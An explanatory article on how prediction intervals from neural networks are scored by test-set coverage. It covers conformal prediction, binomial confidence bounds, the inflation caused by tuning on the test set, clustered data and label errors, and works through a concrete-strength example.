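# Prediction intervals for neural networks: what coverage scores on a test set can certify

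## What a prediction interval claims and how coverage is scored

A prediction interval is a range that accompanies a numerical prediction and should contain the value later observed with a stated probability, such as 90%. By default, a neural network that forecasts a quantity such as energy demand or wind speed returns one number, with no sign of how far off it may be. Pearce, Zaki and colleagues (2018), in *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning*, give the example of a machine that a model expects to fail in 60 days. A range of 45 to 65 days, with 99% probability, is enough to schedule a repair, while the single number may not be. To check prediction intervals, researchers usually take data that the network has not seen and count how many true values fall inside. Interpreting the result is harder than counting, because people use the same number to vouch for one trained network,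 the method that produced it, a single prediction and next year's predictions.

### One prediction and its promise

Suppose a network predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age. For one batch, it predicts 40 megapascals (MPa), with a 90% prediction interval from 32 to 48 MPa. A laboratory later crushes a sample and measures 41 MPa, which is inside the interval. A measurement of 50 MPa would have been outside it. Neither result alone could confirm or refute the 90% figure, which means that out of many intervals made in the same way, about nine in ten should contain the measured strength.

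A 90% prediction interval has a nominal level of 1 − α = 0.9, which means the user accepts a miss rate of α = 0.1. Coverage is the probability that the interval contains the observed value. It may differ from the nominal level, and it is well defined only once we specify whether the probability averages over new batches, new training data, repeated training runs, or some mixture of these.

A prediction interval differs from a confidence interval, though the two look alike on a graph. A batch's measured strength is y = f(x) + ε, where x is the recipe and age, f(x) is the average strength of all batches with that recipe and age, and ε is the batch's deviation from that average. A confidence interval should contain f(x), while a prediction interval should contain y and is wider because it must also allow for ε.

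The variation in ε is data noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, and would remain even if f were known exactly. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about f itself, which comes from limited data and randomness in training. If the two are independent, their variances add, as Pearce and colleagues set out. If the standard deviation is 4 MPa for the noise and 3 MPa for the model, the total is √(16 + 9) = 5 MPa. A normal distribution has 90% of its mass within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, so the 90% prediction interval is 40 ± 8.2, which matches the 32 to 48 in the example. The confidence interval for f(x), which leaves out the noise, is only 40 ± 4.9. With unlimited training data, the model's standard deviation could shrink towards zero, but the prediction interval would still be 40 ± 6.6.

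The border between the two kinds of uncertainty often depends on the chosen class of models (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*), so it is less firm than the arithmetic suggests. If the laboratory starts to record curing temperature, a network can learn part of what used to count as noise.

A prediction interval can be checked once y is observed, but a confidence interval can't be checked directly on real data because nobody observes f(x). Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes point out in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (2021) that checking a prediction interval tests only the total uncertainty, so overestimating the noise can hide an underestimate of model uncertainty.

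### The coverage score

Take a test set of N labelled cases that played no part in training or in setting the width of the intervals. Let Lᵢ and Uᵢ be the lower and upper ends of the interval for case i, and yᵢ the observed value. The coverage score is

PICP = (1/N) × Σ 1{Lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ Uᵢ}

where the term in braces counts 1 if the value lies inside the interval and 0 if it does not. PICP stands for "prediction interval coverage probability", which is an unlucky name, since the quantity is an observed fraction and only an estimate of a probability. Ten batches of concrete might give the following.

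| Batch | 90% interval (MPa) | Measured | Inside? | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32–48 | 41 | yes | 16 |
| 2 | 20–32 | 23 | yes | 12 |
| 3 | 45–65 | 67 | no | 20 |
| 4 | 28–40 | 35 | yes | 12 |
| 5 | 14–24 | 19 | yes | 10 |
| 6 | 38–54 | 39 | yes | 16 |
| 7 | 25–37 | 36 | yes | 12 |
| 8 | 50–72 | 58 | yes | 22 |
| 9 | 30–44 | 28 | no | 14 |
| 10 | 18–28 | 22 | yes | 10 |

Eight of the ten values lie inside their intervals, so the coverage score is 0.80, against a nominal level of 0.90. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty* (2025) sets out the usual interpretation, in which a score below the nominal level indicates an over-confident model and a score far above it indicates an under-confident one. Ideally, the score is very close to the nominal level or slightly above it. With ten cases, one more miss than expected could easily be due to chance.

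Low coverage is also very easy to fix without improving the network. Widening every interval in the table by 2 MPa at each end turns both misses into hits and raises the score to 1.00. *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* (Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman, 2021) gives the limiting case of a model that always returns the whole range of possible values, which has perfect coverage but useless intervals.

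For this reason researchers report the mean prediction interval width (MPIW) alongside the coverage score. In the table it is 14.4 MPa, and after the widening it is 18.4 MPa. Pearce and colleagues build their method on the principle that intervals should be as narrow as possible while still capturing the required share of the data. In their results on a yacht dataset, two methods with 95% intervals had similar coverage scores, 0.98 and 0.96, but their mean widths were 0.30 and 0.17 in standardised units, so the second method's intervals were little more than half as wide. Their comparison on Boston house prices is less conclusive. Both methods fell short of 95%, and the one with higher coverage also had wider intervals, scoring 0.92 with a mean width of 1.16 against 0.89 with a mean width of 0.87.

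Some researchers combine coverage and mean width into one score. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) uses a coverage width-based criterion, in which lower is better. If coverage (PICP) reaches the nominal level μ, the criterion equals the normalised mean width. If it falls short, the width is multiplied by 1 + e^(−50(PICP − μ)). For the ten batches the multiplier is 1 + e⁵, or about 149. One more value inside its interval would have reduced it to 1, so a single batch of concrete can change the criterion by a factor of about 149. The product form also gives zero-width intervals a score of zero, the best possible value, although they capture nothing, a failure that reporting coverage and width separately would reveal. Pearce and colleagues found this defect in an older training objective of the same form, and report that networks sometimes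 arrived at the zero-width solution.

### One level or the whole distribution

Many networks predict a full probability distribution for y, which gives an interval at any level. A coverage score at 90% tests only the 90% interval from that distribution. Haußmann and colleagues distinguish coverage, a yes-or-no check of intervals at a fixed level, from calibration, which requires events given probability p to occur with frequency p, for every p.

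A network's intervals can have the right coverage at one level and be far off at another. Suppose its errors are spread evenly between −9 and +9 MPa, but its intervals are computed from a normal distribution with standard deviation 4.92 MPa. The 90% intervals are ±8.1 MPa and contain exactly 90% of the values, so scoring them alone would not reveal the problem. The 50% intervals are ±3.3 MPa and contain only 37% of the values.

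One can instead score the whole predicted distribution by its log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability density the network assigned to the observed values. But log-likelihood can improve because the central predictions improve, even if the intervals get worse, so it doesn't replace testing the intervals. Sluijterman and colleagues simulated two methods that estimate a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 5. One estimated the mean well and shrank its standard deviation by a tenth; the other put the mean 5% too high and had a correspondingly larger standard deviation. The first had a slightly better log-likelihood, −3.109 against −3.110, but its 68% intervals covered only 57% of outcomes, while those of the second covered 67%.

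### How networks produce intervals

The most direct approach is to have the network output both a predicted value ŷ and a predicted variance σ̂², and train it to minimise (y − ŷ)²/(2σ̂²) + ½ log σ̂² summed over the cases. The first term penalises large errors where the network predicts a small variance, and the second stops it from predicting a large variance everywhere. A 90% interval is then ŷ ± 1.645σ̂, which captures only the noise in the data.

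Ensembles add an estimate of model uncertainty. The developer trains several networks, often five, from different random starting weights, and treats their disagreement as a sign of how poorly the data determine f. Dropout imitates this with a single network by switching off a random part of it on each pass. The spread of predictions over, say, 50 passes then replaces the spread over an ensemble. In a Bayesian neural network, the weights have a probability distribution, which training updates using the data. The exact calculation is impractical for all but very small networks, so practitioners fit a simpler distribution or draw samples.

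Quantile regression estimates percentiles of y directly, such as the 5th and 95th, without assuming a distribution. The network is trained with an asymmetric loss. For the 95th percentile, each MPa by which the observed value exceeds the estimate adds 0.95 to the loss, and each MPa by which it falls below adds 0.05. This pushes the estimate up until about 95% of values lie below it. Pearce and colleagues also include a smoothed form of the coverage score in the training objective, along with the interval width.

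All of these depend on an assumption that may fail: normally distributed noise, a correct prior, or enough data for a large-sample result to apply. Dewolf and colleagues compare four classes of methods and credit only conformal prediction with a general guarantee of coverage. Bayesian methods guarantee coverage if the prior is correct and the inference is exact.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

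Split conformal prediction leaves the trained network unchanged and sets the width of the intervals from its errors on labelled cases not used in training. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) credits the algorithm to Papadopoulos and colleagues. Its simplest form works as follows.

1. Divide the labelled data into a training set and a calibration set of n cases. A test set, if there is to be one, is a third portion.
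2. Train the network on the training set alone, then freeze it. Call its prediction f̂(x).
3. For each calibration case, compute the absolute error |y − f̂(x)|.
4. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest and take the one at rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up". Call this error q̂.
5. For a new input x, report the interval from f̂(x) − q̂ to f̂(x) + q̂.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) expresses step 4 as a quantile at level (1 − α)(1 + 1/n), which selects the same error.

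Suppose the laboratory has 19 calibration batches, with sorted errors in MPa of 0.4, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8, 2.2, 2.7, 3.1, 3.6, 4.0, 4.5, 4.9, 5.3, 5.8, 6.2, 6.7, 7.1, 7.6, 8.2 and 11.5. For 90% intervals the rank is ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, and the eighteenth error is 8.2 MPa. A batch with a predicted strength of 40 MPa gets the interval 31.8 to 48.2 MPa.

If the calibration batches and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability, then the new batch's error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when ranked with the 19 old errors (ties aside). The interval contains the new value exactly when the new error is at most 8.2, which puts it in one of the first 18 places. The probability of that is 18/20, or 90%.

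The same counting explains the n + 1. With ten calibration cases and a 90% target, the formula gives rank ⌈9.9⌉ = 10, and the new error falls at or below the tenth-smallest calibration error with probability 10/11, or 91%. Using the ninth-smallest error, because nine is 90% of ten, would lower that probability to 9/11, or 82%. For any n, the formula gives a probability between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With fewer than nine calibration cases, the rank for a 90% interval exceeds n, so the interval must be infinitely wide.

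Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, stress that the coverage guarantee holds for any model and any data distribution, but that a poor model produces less useful intervals. A network that guessed at random would make large errors on the calibration set, so its intervals would be very wide but still have correct coverage.

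In the simple version, every batch gets the same ±8.2, whether its recipe is routine or strange. Two common variants let the width change from batch to batch. One divides each calibration error by the network's own uncertainty estimate u(x), such as its predicted standard deviation, and reports f̂(x) ± q̂u(x). The other starts from the range predicted by quantile regression. It measures how far each calibration value lies outside its predicted range (a negative number if it lies inside), takes the distance at the same rank as q̂, and moves both ends of every range outward by that amount. If q̂ is 1.5, a predicted range of 33 to 46 becomes 31.5 to 47.5.

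### Three kinds of coverage and four questions

The conformal method's 90% coverage is an average over both new batches and random draws of the calibration set. The laboratory has only one calibration set, which fixes q̂ at 8.2. With q̂ fixed, coverage over future batches is a single number, probably close to but not exactly 90%.

The frozen network together with its q̂ is a fitted rule. Fitted-rule coverage is the probability that this rule's interval contains the measured strength of a new batch from a given population, P(Y ∈ Ĉ(X) | D, U), where Ĉ is the rule, D the data used to build it, and U the random effects of training, such as starting weights. Suppose this coverage is 0.93, and three other laboratories apply the same method to their own samples of batches and get rules with coverages of 0.86, 0.90 and 0.91. Method coverage is the average of fitted-rule coverage over all the datasets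 and training runs that could have occurred. The average for these four rules is 0.90, which is lower than the first laboratory's coverage and higher than the second's.

A method's average coverage can hide fitted rules with much lower coverage. In *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, Bian and Barber (2023) describe an extreme case in which a method has 90% coverage because nine training sets in ten lead to rules that always succeed and the tenth leads to a rule that always fails. They call fitted-rule coverage "training-conditional coverage" and method coverage "marginal coverage". Some authors use "marginal" for any average over inputs, including that of a single fitted rule.

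Pointwise coverage is coverage at one particular input x. Take a rule whose fitted-rule coverage is exactly 0.90. If four batches in five are ordinary mixes and the rule covers 94% of them, it covers only 74% of the remaining high-strength mixes, since 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.90. Even the 74% is an average over many recipes, so pointwise coverage for a particular recipe may differ from it. Sluijterman and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster who gives a wrong point estimate on three days of each month and an interval from −100 to 100 degrees on the other days. The forecaster reaches 90% coverage over the month, but the forecasts are no help in predicting tomorrow's weather. Their formal definition of pointwise coverage fixes x but still averages over training data and training runs. One can also fix the rule, and the two versions can differ.

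Readers may have four different questions about a coverage score of, say, 0.91. A laboratory about to use the network wants to know whether this model's average coverage is right. A researcher publishing the training method for others wants to know whether the method's coverage is right. An engineer with one batch waiting to be poured wants to know whether the coverage is right for that batch. A plant manager who will change cement supplier in the spring wants to know whether the coverage will stay right, which can't be judged from last year's batches unless next year's resemble them. Pouring only the batches with narrow intervals also changes which cases the coverage needs to describe, even if the supplier stays the same.

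### How researchers usually test

The standard test bed in this field dates from 2015, when Hernández-Lobato and Adams chose ten public datasets to compare a new training method with older ones in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2015). Coverage was not part of the original comparison. The smallest dataset holds 308 measurements of yacht hulls, and the largest holds 515,345 songs with their release years. The other eight cover Boston house prices, concrete strength, the energy efficiency of buildings, the motion of a robot arm, naval propulsion, power plant output, protein structure and the quality of red wine.

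For each dataset, they rescaled the variables to zero mean and unit variance and randomly assigned 90% of the cases to training and 10% to testing. They then trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units (100 for the two largest datasets) for 40 passes over the data. They repeated the split and the training 20 times and averaged the results, but used only five splits for the protein data and one for the songs. They scored the networks on log-likelihood and the typical size of the prediction error.

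Later work on dropout and on ensembles followed this procedure closely enough for their tables to be comparable. Pearce and colleagues added coverage to it. They aimed for 95% coverage on the same ten datasets and reported the coverage score and mean width, each averaged over the splits with a standard error, except for the song data, which has only one split and therefore no standard error. Dewolf and colleagues used a different set of ten datasets, 50 splits with 20% of the cases for testing, and a 90% level. Where a method needed calibration, they set aside half of the training portion for it. *Energy Score-Guided Neural Gaussian Mixture Model for Predictive Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) still reports the coverage score with mean width on real datasets.

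The test sets behind such tables can be small. A tenth of the yacht data is 31 measurements, so a single measurement changes the score of a split by more than three percentage points. Twenty splits are also not equivalent to twenty separate datasets, since any two of the training sets share at least 80% of the full data. Outside the benchmark tables, testers often use only one split. In the basic procedure that Sluijterman and colleagues describe, the tester splits one real dataset once, trains on one part, and reports the fraction of the other part that falls inside the intervals.

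## What one test set establishes about one trained model

A laboratory that plans to use one frozen network with one fixed q̂ needs to know one number, the fitted-rule coverage, written c below. It can estimate c from a test set. The estimate has a known margin of error if the rule stays fixed and the test cases are independent draws from the population on which the laboratory will use the rule. Testers often break one of these conditions without noticing, and the usual formulas then give a margin that is too small.

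### Why the number of hits is binomial

A test batch is a hit if its measured strength lies inside its interval. Once the rule is fixed, a batch drawn at random is a hit with probability c, by the definition of fitted-rule coverage. This holds even if the rule covers some kinds of batch better than others. In the earlier example, the rule covers 94% of ordinary mixes and 74% of high-strength ones, but each draw has the same 90% chance of a hit because the kind of mix drawn is also random.

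Because the draws are independent, any particular sequence of k hits and N − k misses has probability cᵏ(1 − c)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. Adding up all the orders in which the hits could occur gives the probability of K hits in total:

P(K = k) = N!/(k!(N − k)!) × cᵏ(1 − c)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

The number of covered test points, K, follows a binomial distribution, so the coverage score K/N has mean c, the true coverage, and standard deviation √(c(1 − c)/N). For c = 0.9 and N = 1,000, the standard deviation is 0.0095, so the score is usually within one or two percentage points of the true coverage. The derivation requires no assumption about the network or the shape of its errors.

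Zwart (2026) applies the same argument to classifiers with split conformal prediction in *Conformal Tradeoffs*. Once calibration has fixed the rule, the count in a separate audit set is binomial. Boman (2026) points out in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* that the score depends on two random draws. The calibration set determines c, which follows a beta distribution, and the test set determines how far the score falls from c. The binomial distribution describes only the variation from the test set.

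The test cases must also be separate from the calibration cases. The laboratory set q̂ to the eighteenth smallest of 19 calibration errors, so exactly 18 of those 19 batches are hits, and the score on them would be 94.7% even if the network guessed at random.

### From a score to a confidence interval

Suppose 900 of 1,000 test batches are hits. The textbook 95% confidence interval, called the Wald interval, takes the score p̂ and adds and subtracts 1.96 estimated standard deviations:

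0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000) = 0.90 ± 0.019

The fitted-rule coverage c is therefore probably between 0.88 and 0.92. More exactly, the procedure yields an interval that contains c for about 95% of test sets.

With fewer cases, or with coverage close to 1, the Wald interval is unreliable. For the ten concrete batches with eight hits, it runs from 0.55 to 1.05, although a probability cannot exceed 1. If all ten had been hits, the estimated standard deviation would have been zero and the interval would have been the single point 1.00. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that the interval can also be unreliable in large samples. When the true proportion is 0.005, which here would be the miss rate of a rule with 99.5% coverage, a nominal 95% Wald interval contains the true value 94.5% of the time with 591 cases but only 79.2% of the time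 with 592. The drop occurs because the count must be a whole number, and adding one case can shift the interval for a fairly common count so that it no longer contains the true value.

Two better intervals are in common use. The Wilson interval collects every value of c that lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the score, where the standard deviation comes from c itself and not from the score. With z = 1.96, solving for c gives

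(K + z²/2)/(N + z²) ± z√N/(N + z²) × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4N))

The centre of the Wilson interval is slightly closer to one half than the score is, as if the tester had added about two hits and two misses. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower end is the value of c at which K or more hits would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the value at which K or fewer would. For eight hits in ten, the Wilson interval is 0.49 to 0.94 and the Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.44 to 0.97. For 900 hits in 1,000, the Wilson interval is 0.880 to 0.917 and the Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.880 to 0.918, so the choice hardly matters at that size.

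Statisticians disagree about whether to use the Clopper–Pearson or the Wilson interval in small samples. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is, but often more, so it is wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and recommend the Wilson interval, or a similar Bayesian one, for 40 cases or fewer. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) prefer Clopper–Pearson for coverage scores because approximations are weakest at the levels of interest, such as 0.95 and 0.99. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulated samples of 10 to 250 cases and found both the Clopper–Pearson and Wilson intervals acceptable, while the Wald interval sometimes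 contained the true value in 60% of samples or fewer.

People disagree about the Wilson and exact intervals mostly because they use them for different purposes. The Wilson interval describes a test result well. If someone will rely on the statement "coverage is at least 99%", the exact method's guarantee justifies a somewhat longer interval.

### How many hits show that coverage is high enough

To show that coverage is at least 90%, the tester needs only a lower confidence bound, so the whole 5% risk of error can go there. The tester finds the smallest number of hits that a rule with exactly 90% coverage would reach no more than 5% of the time. With 1,000 test cases, that number is 916. Such a rule gets 916 or more hits with a probability of 4.9%, and any rule with lower coverage does so less often. Scores of 0.90 and 0.91 are therefore too low to show 90% coverage. From 900 hits, the tester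 can conclude with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 88.3%.

High levels need many cases even when nothing goes wrong. If all N test cases are hits, the exact lower bound with 95% confidence is the value of c that solves cᴺ = 0.05, or c = 0.05^(1/N). For 99% coverage we need 0.99ᴺ ≤ 0.05, which gives

N ≥ ln 0.05/ln 0.99 = 298.07

so the test takes 299 cases without a miss. With one miss it takes 473. The same calculation gives 59 cases for 95% coverage and 29 for 90%. A quick approximation for the lower bound is 1 − 3/N, since ln 0.05 is close to −3. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026), a study of Parkinsonian disorders, reports such a case. All of its 43 test records were covered, which gives a lower bound of 93.3%. The 31 yacht measurements in a standard test split could not establish 95% coverage even with a perfect score, because a rule with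 95% coverage would cover all 31 about 20% of the time.

A one-sided Wilson bound reaches 99% after 268 hits without a miss, 31 fewer than the exact bound requires. But a rule with 99% coverage has a 6.8% chance of passing the Wilson test, which is higher than the nominal 5%.

A test can also be too hard for good rules. A rule with 99.5% coverage has only a 22% chance of covering 299 cases without a miss, and a rule with 99.9% coverage still misses at least once about a quarter of the time. Testers who want good rules to pass need to use more cases and allow some misses. They should fix both numbers beforehand, because adding cases until the bound looks good changes the probabilities.

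### Adequate, inadequate or undecided

A test against a required level shows that coverage is adequate if the lower bound reaches that level, and inadequate if the upper bound falls below it. Otherwise the data are compatible with both, and the result is undecided. The table gives the 95% Wilson interval for a score of 0.90 and the numbers of hits that lead to each verdict when the required coverage is 90%. The verdicts use exact binomial probabilities, with a 5% risk of error on each side.

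| Test cases | Interval if the score is 0.90 | Shown adequate | Undecided | Shown inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.786–0.957 | 49 or more | 41–48 | 40 or fewer |
| 100 | 0.826–0.945 | 96 or more | 85–95 | 84 or fewer |
| 200 | 0.851–0.934 | 188 or more | 173–187 | 172 or fewer |
| 500 | 0.871–0.923 | 462 or more | 439–461 | 438 or fewer |
| 1,000 | 0.880–0.917 | 916 or more | 884–915 | 883 or fewer |
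| 5,000 | 0.891–0.908 | 4,536 or more | 4,465–4,535 | 4,464 or fewer |

The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so halving it requires about four times as many. In Anglin's sample-size tables for 95% intervals, a true proportion of 0.90 requires 145 cases for a margin of 0.05 and 562 for a margin of 0.025.

A rule whose coverage is exactly 90% will be shown to meet a 90% requirement at most 5% of the time, however many cases are tested, because its coverage is no higher than the requirement. With 1,000 cases, a rule with 92% coverage passes about 70% of the time, and one with 93% coverage passes about 96% of the time. A developer who must demonstrate 90% coverage therefore has to build intervals that cover somewhat more than 90%, or agree in advance on a lower requirement, such as 88%.

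Many published checks apply a weaker test, whether the score differs significantly from the nominal level. Pernot (2022), in *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry*, examined 95% intervals for the vibrational energies of 99 molecules. He reported that the coverage score of 0.92, or 91 hits, was not significantly different from the target. But the Wilson interval for 91 hits out of 99 is 0.85 to 0.96, so the score is not significantly different from 0.86 either. The result counts as undecided, because a rule with 86% coverage misses almost three times as often as promised.

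When a test set is small, failing to reject the nominal level is weak evidence that the intervals achieve it, because a test on few cases rarely rejects anything. Pernot calculates that about 150 cases are needed for an 80% chance of telling a score of 0.99 from a target of 0.95. With a large test set, the test can reject a rule for a deviation too small to matter. In *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty*, Pernot (2024) tested 95% intervals on 33 datasets of material properties and softened the criterion by accepting any score whose confidence interval overlapped the range from 0.945 to 0.955. He validated 18 datasets, rejected five and judged ten untestable because of extreme errors. The five rejected datasets had scores slightly above the target, at most 0.97, so their intervals were a little too wide, which many users would accept.

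Banking regulators have an official category for inconclusive test results. The Basel Committee (2020) calculates how many misses a bank's risk model would produce in 250 independent observations. An accurate model, with 99% coverage, has exactly five misses in 6.7% of samples. A model with only 98% coverage, twice the permitted miss rate, has four or fewer in 44% of samples, so a low count is weak evidence of accuracy. The Saudi central bank, SAMA, applies the same scheme, and its *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones* describes an amber zone between green and red. Results in this zone "could be consistent with either accurate or inaccurate models", and the bank being tested should supply further information.

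### Tuning on the test set and picking a winner

The binomial law applies only if the rule for constructing the intervals was fixed before anyone looked at the test results. Suppose a developer finds a score of 0.87, widens all the intervals by a tenth, scores them again on the same cases and stops because the score has reached 0.90. With that stopping condition, the final score would have been 0.90 whatever the true coverage. The developer has used the test set for calibration and needs new cases to test the widened intervals.

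Developers usually tune on a test set indirectly, by trying several learning rates or network sizes and keeping the one with the best test result. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how this affects reported classification accuracy. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run they drew 30 random settings and compared the best setting on the test set with the best on a separate validation set. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by between 0.1 and 2.8 percentage points, averaged over 30 runs for each type of network. The ranking of the networks barely changed, and for 35 of the 40 combinations of network and benchmark, the increase was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

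These results are reassuring for a leaderboard, where every entrant's score is inflated by a similar amount, but less so for a test against a fixed requirement. With 1,000 cases, a score must exceed the nominal level by 1.6 points to prove that the model's coverage reaches that level, so an inflation of one or two points can determine whether the model passes. Fregonara and colleagues did not test regression, and they cite earlier work suggesting that the effect may be larger there. They also chose settings at random, whereas a developer who studies each result before choosing the next setting can overfit the test set more.

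Picking the best of several finished models by their test scores also inflates the winner's score, even without any tuning. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the example of 50 models that all have a true accuracy of 86%. On a test set of 200 cases, the best of them should score about 91.2%, about five points higher by luck. The same happens with interval coverage. If 20 interval rules each have a true coverage of exactly 90% and their results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets at least 916 hits in 1,000. Results on a shared test set are usually correlated, which lowers this chance but does not remove the problem.

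The simplest correction is to divide the permitted risk of error by the number of rules. For 20 rules, each must pass at a risk of 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which raises the requirement from 916 to 927 hits in 1,000. The chance of wrongly certifying any of them is then at most 5%, however correlated their results are. This works only if the tester fixed the list of rules before the test. If each new rule depends on earlier scores, the number of rules that could have arisen is much larger than the number tried. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback? (2026)* analyses leaderboards that track only the best results so far. With a fixed number of criteria, such as coverage and width, the test size needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. With many criteria, it can grow with the square root, so a hundred times as many submissions could need about ten times as many cases.

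Baygin and colleagues recommend leaving a final test set unused until all choices are complete. The selected model is then a single fitted rule, so the original threshold of 916 applies. In *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets*, Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025) warn that choosing the smallest of several valid conformal sets can invalidate their coverage guarantee. They offer a correction for stable selection procedures, meaning those in which small changes in the data rarely change the choice. Even without this correction, a fresh test set can measure the coverage of the selected model, including one chosen for its narrow intervals.

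### Clustered and time-ordered cases

Test cases often come in groups. A laboratory may have 1,000 batches from 50 plants, 20 from each. If the network misjudges the cement at one plant, its intervals may miss the results for most of that plant's batches. The 1,000 results then contain less information about coverage than 1,000 independent ones.

Survey statisticians measure the loss by the design effect, which Anglin applies to test sets:

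design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

Here B is the number of cases per cluster and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in hits and misses that lies between clusters. It ranges from 0, where the clusters don't matter, to 1, where the batches from each plant are all hits or all misses. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 19 = 2.9 and the effective sample size is 1,000/2.9 = 345. A second correction allows for the small number of clusters by replacing the normal distribution with a t distribution with 50 − 1 = 49 degrees of freedom. This multiplies the effective size by (1.960/2.010)², reducing it to 328. With 900 hits in the 1,000 batches, the Wilson interval at an effective size of 328 runs from 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.88 to 0.92 for independent batches.

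Even a weak correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size when clusters are large. With the same ρ but ten plants of 100 batches each, the design effect is 10.9 and the effective size before the second correction is 92. Collecting more batches from the same ten plants would barely increase the effective size, since it cannot exceed 10/0.1 = 100.

Anglin checked the corrections in a simulation with 20 people who each contributed about 30 texts, with ρ about 0.1. With the adjustment for effective size alone, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 93.0% of the time, and adding the second correction raised this to 94.7%. The tester must estimate ρ from the same data, which is hard with few clusters. Baygin and colleagues count 600 recordings of brain activity from 30 people as 30 independent units if the claim concerns new people. This is the strictest position and corresponds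 to ρ = 1. With ρ = 0.1, the same recordings would count as 207 independent cases. The strict count is safe when nobody has a reliable estimate of ρ.

If batches from the same plant are in both the training set and the test set, no formula for the effective size can correct the problem. The network may have learned that plant's peculiarities, so its score applies to new batches from known plants and probably overstates the rule's coverage for plants that become customers later. The tester has to put all of a plant's batches in either the training set or the test set.

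Misses can also cluster when forecasts are made in sequence. For example, a network that underestimates energy demand during a heatwave may miss for many hours in a row. If the correlation between hits k hours apart is rᵏ, a long series of N hours provides about as much information about coverage as N(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent hours. With r = 0.5, 1,000 hours count as about 333. Correcting for correlation can't make up for a test period without a heatwave, because such a period doesn't represent the conditions of later use.

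### Wrong labels

A coverage score compares intervals with recorded values, which may differ from the true ones. The rule with 90% intervals of ±8.2 MPa, for example, has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 MPa. If the testing machine adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 MPa, the combined standard deviation is √(25 + 4) ≈ 5.4 MPa. The expected score falls to 87%, although the rule still covers 90% of true strengths.

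If the same machine also supplied the calibration data, the bias goes the other way. Calibration widens the intervals to ±8.9 MPa, and they contain 90% of recorded values but 92% of true strengths. Pernot (2022) recommends that the intervals used in such a test allow for errors in both the prediction and the reference value. If these errors are independent, the tester adds the squares of their half-widths and takes the square root of the sum. Here the machine's 90% half-width is 3.3 MPa, and √(8.2² + 3.3²) gives ±8.9 MPa, which restores the expected score to 90%. A tester who understates the machine's error will still attribute part of it to the network.

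Mix-ups are harder to correct, because a swapped sample can be wrong by any amount. Suppose up to 30 of the 1,000 recorded strengths belong to other batches, and nobody knows which. With 900 recorded hits, the true number could be anywhere from 870 to 930, and the table lists opposite conclusions for those two numbers. A larger test set with the same share of mix-ups would not narrow this range of ±3 percentage points. The remedy is to remeasure some batches, chosen at random from both hits and misses. Remeasuring only the misses could only raise the score, because it would correct false misses but not false hits.

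## Why one test set says little about a training method

The margins of error in the previous section apply to one fitted rule. Method coverage is an average over many such rules, and a score on a single test set measures only one of them. In the 2023 version of their paper, Sluijterman and colleagues conclude that nobody can test the quality of a prediction interval on a single dataset. This is correct for methods but too strong for the one fitted rule being tested.

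### Five hundred scores from one correct method

Sluijterman and colleagues note that an interval is random, because a different training sample or different starting weights would have produced a different one. A coverage score describes only the training run that produced the intervals. To estimate method coverage, the tester has to collect new training data, retrain and score the new intervals many times.

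Their example uses a straight line, for which statistics textbooks give an exactly correct interval. They drew 25 training points with x between −2 and 2 and y equal to x plus normal noise with standard deviation 0.1. They fitted a line, built 80% prediction intervals and scored them on 500 test points. Over 500 repetitions with new data, the scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.92, although the method's coverage is exactly 80%.

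Little of that range comes from the test sets. With 500 test points, the binomial standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, so if every fitted rule had 80% coverage, nearly all the scores would lie between 0.75 and 0.85. The rest of the spread is real variation between rules. The textbook interval is

f̂(x) ± 1.32 × s × √(1 + h(x))

where s is the noise level estimated from the 25 points and h(x) allows for uncertainty about the line. With so few points, s is typically wrong by about 15%. A rule whose s is 15% too small covers only about 74% of new outcomes, and one whose s is 15% too large covers about 87%. The standard deviation of fitted-rule coverage is therefore about 0.07, and the sampling error of the test sets accounts for only about 6% of the variance in the scores.

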